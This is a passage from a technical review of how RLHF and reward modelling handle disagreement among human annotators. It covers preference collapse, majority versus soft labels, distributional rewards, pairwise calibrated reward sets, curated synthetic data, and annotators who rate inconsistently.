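Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general formula for two responses. If a share p of people prefer a response, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

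π_ref(response) · p^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They attribute more of this to the starting model. If that model almost never writes the response a minority prefers, the trained policy won't either, even with a perfect reward model.

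Writing A 98% of the time can be reasonable. If each user gets one poem and the developer knows nothing about the users, always writing A pleases the 60% who prefer it, while writing A 60% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching the proportions makes more sense when users see several answers, or when a model's answers to a contested question reach millions of readers. To please nearly everyone, the developer has to know who prefers which poem, and a single reward doesn't contain that information.

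### Changing the drift penalty

Besides limiting drift, the penalty keeps the policy's responses spread out. Slocum and colleagues separate the two effects by giving the spread its own weight, α. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the 60/40 split becomes 88% A when α is 0.2 and stays at 60% when α is 1.

Intermediate values of α worked best in their experiments because quality fell when α was high. They suggest noisy labels may be one reason. If some of the 40% chose B by accident, favouring the majority removes errors.

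Xiao and colleagues replace the drift penalty with a bonus for spread that makes the policy match the reward model's proportions exactly. Applied directly, the bonus made one small model write unnatural text. Limiting it to responses that are plausible under the starting model worked better. This version brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's proportions than standard RLHF did. Neither remedy helps if the reward model learned from a teacher that always chose the majority's favourite, because the proportions are already missing from its training data.

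### Steps that remove disagreement

Hard labels can preserve disagreement if each comes from one randomly chosen person, because the reward model can recover the 60/40 split from many similar pairs. Combining several votes into one hard label understates the disagreement. If five people judge each pair and the majority decides, A wins 68% of the labels, and the gap rises from 0.41 to 0.77. A's share approaches 100% as the panel grows. Halpern and colleagues report that preference datasets typically reduce several annotators' votes to a majority label.

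Majority labels can also change which response ranks first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that a sufficiently flexible Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. Training on majority labels instead ranks them by the Copeland rule, which counts the majority contests each one wins. Suppose that 51 of 100 readers rank a joke poem first and 49 rank it last, while 90 prefer a gentle rhyme to a clumsy one. The joke poem ranks first under the Copeland rule because it beats both rhymes by 51 to 49. The gentle rhyme ranks first by Borda score because it wins 69.5% of its comparisons on average, against 51% for the joke poem.

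| Poem | Average share of comparisons won | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 51% | 2 |
| Gentle rhyme | 69.5% | 1 |
| Clumsy rhyme | 29.5% | 0 |

Individual labels rank the gentle rhyme first, while majority labels rank the joke first, although nearly half the readers like it least. However, the Borda ranking can favour bland responses that few people object to.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well a panel of language models can substitute for a panel of people. They had 32 models label three sets of language-inference questions that many people had also labelled. They then compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it, rather than reducing the models' answers to a majority vote.

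They expressed the panel's error as the number of randomly drawn human labels per question that would give the same squared error. On a question where people split 60/40, one human label has an expected squared error of 0.48, and the average of m labels has an expected squared error of 0.48/m. A panel that splits 90/10 on that question has a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so it is equivalent to about 2.7 human labels.

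Together, the 32 models were as useful as 2.3 to 3.75 human labels, depending on the task. The estimate for an unlimited number of similar models was only 2.4 to 4.0, because the models share many errors. The tasks involved judging whether one sentence follows from or explains another, so the figures could differ for preference pairs.

Filtering can remove contested pairs, the ones people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide people. A filter that keeps only the pairs on which models agree, like the one used for Skywork-Reward-V2, is therefore likely to discard contested pairs more often than others. If 30% of pairs are contested and a filter keeps half of those but 90% of the rest, the contested share falls to 19%. A developer could use disagreement between models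 to find contested pairs and send them to people.

### How reward models and judges treat contested pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different winners and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

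The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and looked for causes. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting, unclear prompts and taste in creative writing were also common causes. Factual or other errors in the responses contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively.

Reward models scored many contested pairs as if people agreed about them. One model was trained to predict average helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed on the winner, and still differed by 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. When most annotators called a tie, the average difference was 0.86.

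Language models acting as judges were just as decisive. The table shows how often they picked a winner when they could have called a tie.

| Human votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When people disagreed about whether a response that complied with a sensitive request was better than one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A teacher model with this tendency would replace people's disagreement with a fairly consistent preference for compliance.

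### Soft labels and distributional rewards

The simplest remedy is to train on the proportion of annotators who prefer each response. If six of ten choose response A, its soft label is 0.6. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that many datasets have only one binary label per pair, so there are no votes to average. The proportions are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points when ten annotators split 60/40.

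Collecting ten labels per pair may be a poor use of a budget. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained a judge to predict the proportion of people who prefer each response, using 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. This judge did worse than judges trained on a larger set of single labels, probably because the larger set covered more kinds of prompt. Single labels from randomly chosen annotators can teach a model the average split, but they show whether a particular pair is contested only if the model can compare it with similar pairs.

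A soft label of 0.6 also leaves out how strongly people feel. A distributional reward gives each response a range of scores instead of one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had their reward model predict the mean and variance of each response's scores, which they treated as normally distributed. The model predicts a tie when two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference when they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference when they differ by more.

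Suppose A's mean score is 0.5 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, about 95% of them call it a tie or slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 3, about 37% strongly prefer A and 25% strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same gap of 0.5 in both cases.

The researchers tested whether reward models could tell strongly contested pairs from agreed ones. Ordinary reward models had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their mean-and-variance model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary models did. A related model that predicted the full distribution of ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both models did better than chance, but not well enough to detect contested pairs reliably.

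Training needs several graded votes per pair. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing contested pairs from policy training or handling them separately. Removing them stops the policy from learning one side's view, but it also discards the minority's preference. High variance shows that a response is divisive, but not who likes it.

### Whether models can supply the proportions

Collecting several human votes per pair is expensive, so developers would like a teacher model to estimate how annotators would split. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on HelpSteer2 and four datasets about hate speech and emotion. One asked a model what share of annotators would choose a label, and the other sampled the model's own answer ten times and counted the results. Asking directly gave better estimates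 of the human split in over 90% of comparisons. This suggests that soft labels made by repeatedly sampling a teacher are poor estimates of how people split.

Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the most contested items. In a small sample, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way. Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step helped.

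For preference pairs, even the best predictions of disagreement correlated only weakly with actual disagreement (0.23 on a random sample from HelpSteer2). Two small models that the researchers trained on human votes scored 0.00 and 0.02 on the same measure, although they did better than the large models on the other four datasets.

On contested HelpSteer2 pairs, one small model was off by 9.4 percentage points on average, against 18.0 for the best large model, but it may have learned little more than to predict a split of about 50%. The researchers had chosen pairs on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes, so guessing 50% every time would be off by at most 17 points, and by 10 points on a 3–2 split.

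*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites similar evidence that the label distributions of language models only partly match human disagreement and differ from model to model. Teacher models can help developers find pairs that people may disagree about, but the proportion of people who prefer each response should come from human votes. A developer could also correct a teacher's estimates of these proportions with human votes on a random sample, as with other teacher errors.

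### Separate rewards for groups and users

If the developer knows who gave each label, they can train a separate reward model for each group or user. This can preserve differences between people's rewards that are lost when their labels are pooled into proportions.

Halpern and colleagues warn that groups are a crude solution. Demographic traits explain only part of people's disagreement, and small groups may have too few labels to train on. Learning a reward for each user requires repeated choices from that person or strong assumptions about how users resemble one another. It may also reinforce the user's existing views, and the benefit can be small, as in PRISM-X. Methods such as FSPO adapt to individual users without training a separate model for each one.

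### Pairwise calibrated sets of rewards

Halpern and colleagues propose a method that needs several votes per pair but no information about who cast them. They train a small set of reward functions and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight voting for A equals the share of people who prefer A. For an approximate match, they require

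average of (weighted share of rewards for A − share of people for A)² ≤ ε

Two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are enough to represent the 60/40 split over the poems. The developer can train a separate policy on each, so that one of them keeps the minority's preference. The developer can then show users answers from every policy, pick the policy that suits each user, or choose one at random according to the weights.

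A calibrated set doesn't reveal which combinations of tastes real people have. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the rhymed poem, and in another pair 70% prefer a short explanation of tax to a long one. Both of these sets match the votes perfectly:

| Tastes of the reward function | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymed poem, short explanation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rhymed poem, long explanation | 0.3 | 0 |
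| Unrhymed poem, short explanation | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unrhymed poem, long explanation | 0 | 0.3 |

The votes alone can't show which set is closer to the truth. The method therefore keeps disagreement on each pair but recovers only part of the reward diversity.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, but an approximate one can be small. The paper proves that a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough. In a simple version of the argument, k people are drawn at random and their reward functions are weighted equally. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, however large the population.

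Another theorem limits how much of the weight can belong to extreme reward functions that most people would reject. The limit is very loose at realistic levels of disagreement. In MultiPref, even a reward function that always matches the majority disagrees with 37% of the votes. With an ε of 0.01, a reward function would count as extreme only if it disagreed with more than 100% of the votes, which is impossible.

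Nobody observes people's true reward functions, so the researchers build the set one function at a time. They train the first on the vote shares. If it ranks A above B on a pair where the vote was 60/40 for A, it overstates A's share by 40 points. The researchers train the next function on that error, which makes it more likely to rank B higher. After adding each function, they recalculate the weights on all of them.

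In one study, researchers trained sets of eight reward models on four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from other models. On every dataset, two to four reward models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward function could, and improvement levelled off at about six models.

This is an easy test to pass on some of the datasets, because the comparison treats the single reward function as predicting that everyone prefers the response it scores higher. Two reward functions that always disagree, with equal weights, would predict 50/50 on every pair. This set is useless, but it would beat the best single function whenever the majority's average share is below 75%. The average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. It was 84% on Reddit summaries, so the result there is better evidence that the method learned something about people's preferences.

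The reward models in each set ranked new responses differently. But the researchers didn't train a policy on each model or ask people whether the rankings matched a recognisable point of view.

### Retraining on curated synthetic data

Preference collapse can build up over several generations of models. Suppose a model writes many poems, a selection rule picks which to keep, and the next model trains on those. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process. In each round, the rule picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(reward). With many candidates and one reward, each round multiplies every response's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

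With a reward gap of 0.41, the odds of rhyme against no rhyme grow by half in each round. After ten rounds, a model that started with equal odds writes rhymed poems 98% of the time. Training a policy once with a β of 0.1 gives the same result. After more rounds, unrhymed poems almost disappear.

The outcome can be different if the developer alternates between two selection criteria. Let r₁ favour rhyme and r₂ favour unrhymed poems, and let q be the share of selections that use r₁. The update becomes

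new probability = old probability × [q · exp(r₁)/Z₁ + (1 − q) · exp(r₂)/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). As rhymed poems become common, Z₁ rises and each further selection by r₁ adds less. Unrhymed poems become rare, so r₂ boosts them more. The paper proves that the model then keeps both kinds, in proportions close to q and 1 − q if the criteria are different enough. The variance of each reward stays above zero, whereas with one criterion it falls to zero.

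The final share of rhymed poems also depends on how strongly each criterion favours one kind of poem. If q is 0.6 and each criterion gives the kind it favours a score 3 points higher, the equation gives a final share of 61% rhymed poems. With a gap of 1 point, the share is 72%. With a gap of 0.41 or less, the unrhymed poems disappear, even though r₂ is used for 40% of the selections. A minority's weak preferences can therefore be lost even when the developer represents them in the right proportion.

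The proof makes several assumptions:

- The responses that score highest on each criterion form separate groups, and the starting model produces both.
- Each criterion gives little reward to the other's favourites.
- Responses outside these groups lose probability in every round.
- The number of candidates is very large, and each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly.

Real training meets these conditions only partly. Falahati and colleagues tested the process on small images with two criteria, each favouring one kind of object, and measured variety by entropy. When the criteria had equal influence, entropy was 1.10, so other kinds of image survived too. It fell to 0.79 with a 60/40 split and to 0.04 with a 70/30 split, nearly as low as with a single criterion. A 70/30 mixture of two kinds would have an entropy of 0.61, so in this test the kind favoured by the criterion with 30%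 of the influence almost vanished.

In a test with text, GPT-2 learned from two criteria with different target lengths, and its responses stayed more varied in length when the targets were further apart. No people judged the outputs in either test.

For synthetic preference data, the theory suggests keeping people's conflicting criteria separate instead of averaging them into one reward before selection. Using several teacher models won't help much if they prefer the same responses, because they then act as a single criterion.

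### Disagreement without a stable preference

All these methods assume that a minority vote reflects a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many votes don't. People may answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or misunderstand the task. They may also apply a word such as "helpful" differently. On this view, researchers should check that votes reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

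Some people in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One annotator rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Researchers classified 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% to a lack of any real opinion, 32% to opinions formed on the spot and 9% to problems with the task.

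They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

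These figures don't show how much disagreement is meaningless. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so 57% is not an estimate for all ratings. Ratings from 0 to 100 are also less stable than choices between two responses, since a person can use the scale differently on different days and still prefer the same response. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Some of this difference could come from the scale's upper limit, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators might therefore remove people with more moderate views.

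One reply to the objection is that better noise models can account for the inconsistency. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for opinions formed on the spot, but argue that it fails when a person has no preference at all, or when their choices depend on wording or order.

Another reply is that many disagreements have understandable causes. The responses in contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 often differed in length, format or interpretation of the prompt, which people plausibly care about. But a plausible cause doesn't prove that the same person would make the same choice again. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they could identify annotators from their past judgements, although there were only four in each dataset.

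The objection is most serious for methods that use vote shares without records of who voted. A 60/40 split could arise when 50% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B and 20% choose at random. A calibrated set of rewards would give B's supporters a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.3, and could represent the random choices as consistent tastes.

A developer can check for this by having annotators judge some pairs again on another day, with the order of the responses swapped and the prompt slightly reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest even a small set of repeated items would be useful, but they leave open how many repeats are enough and whether filtering or reweighting the votes afterwards would produce a better reward model.
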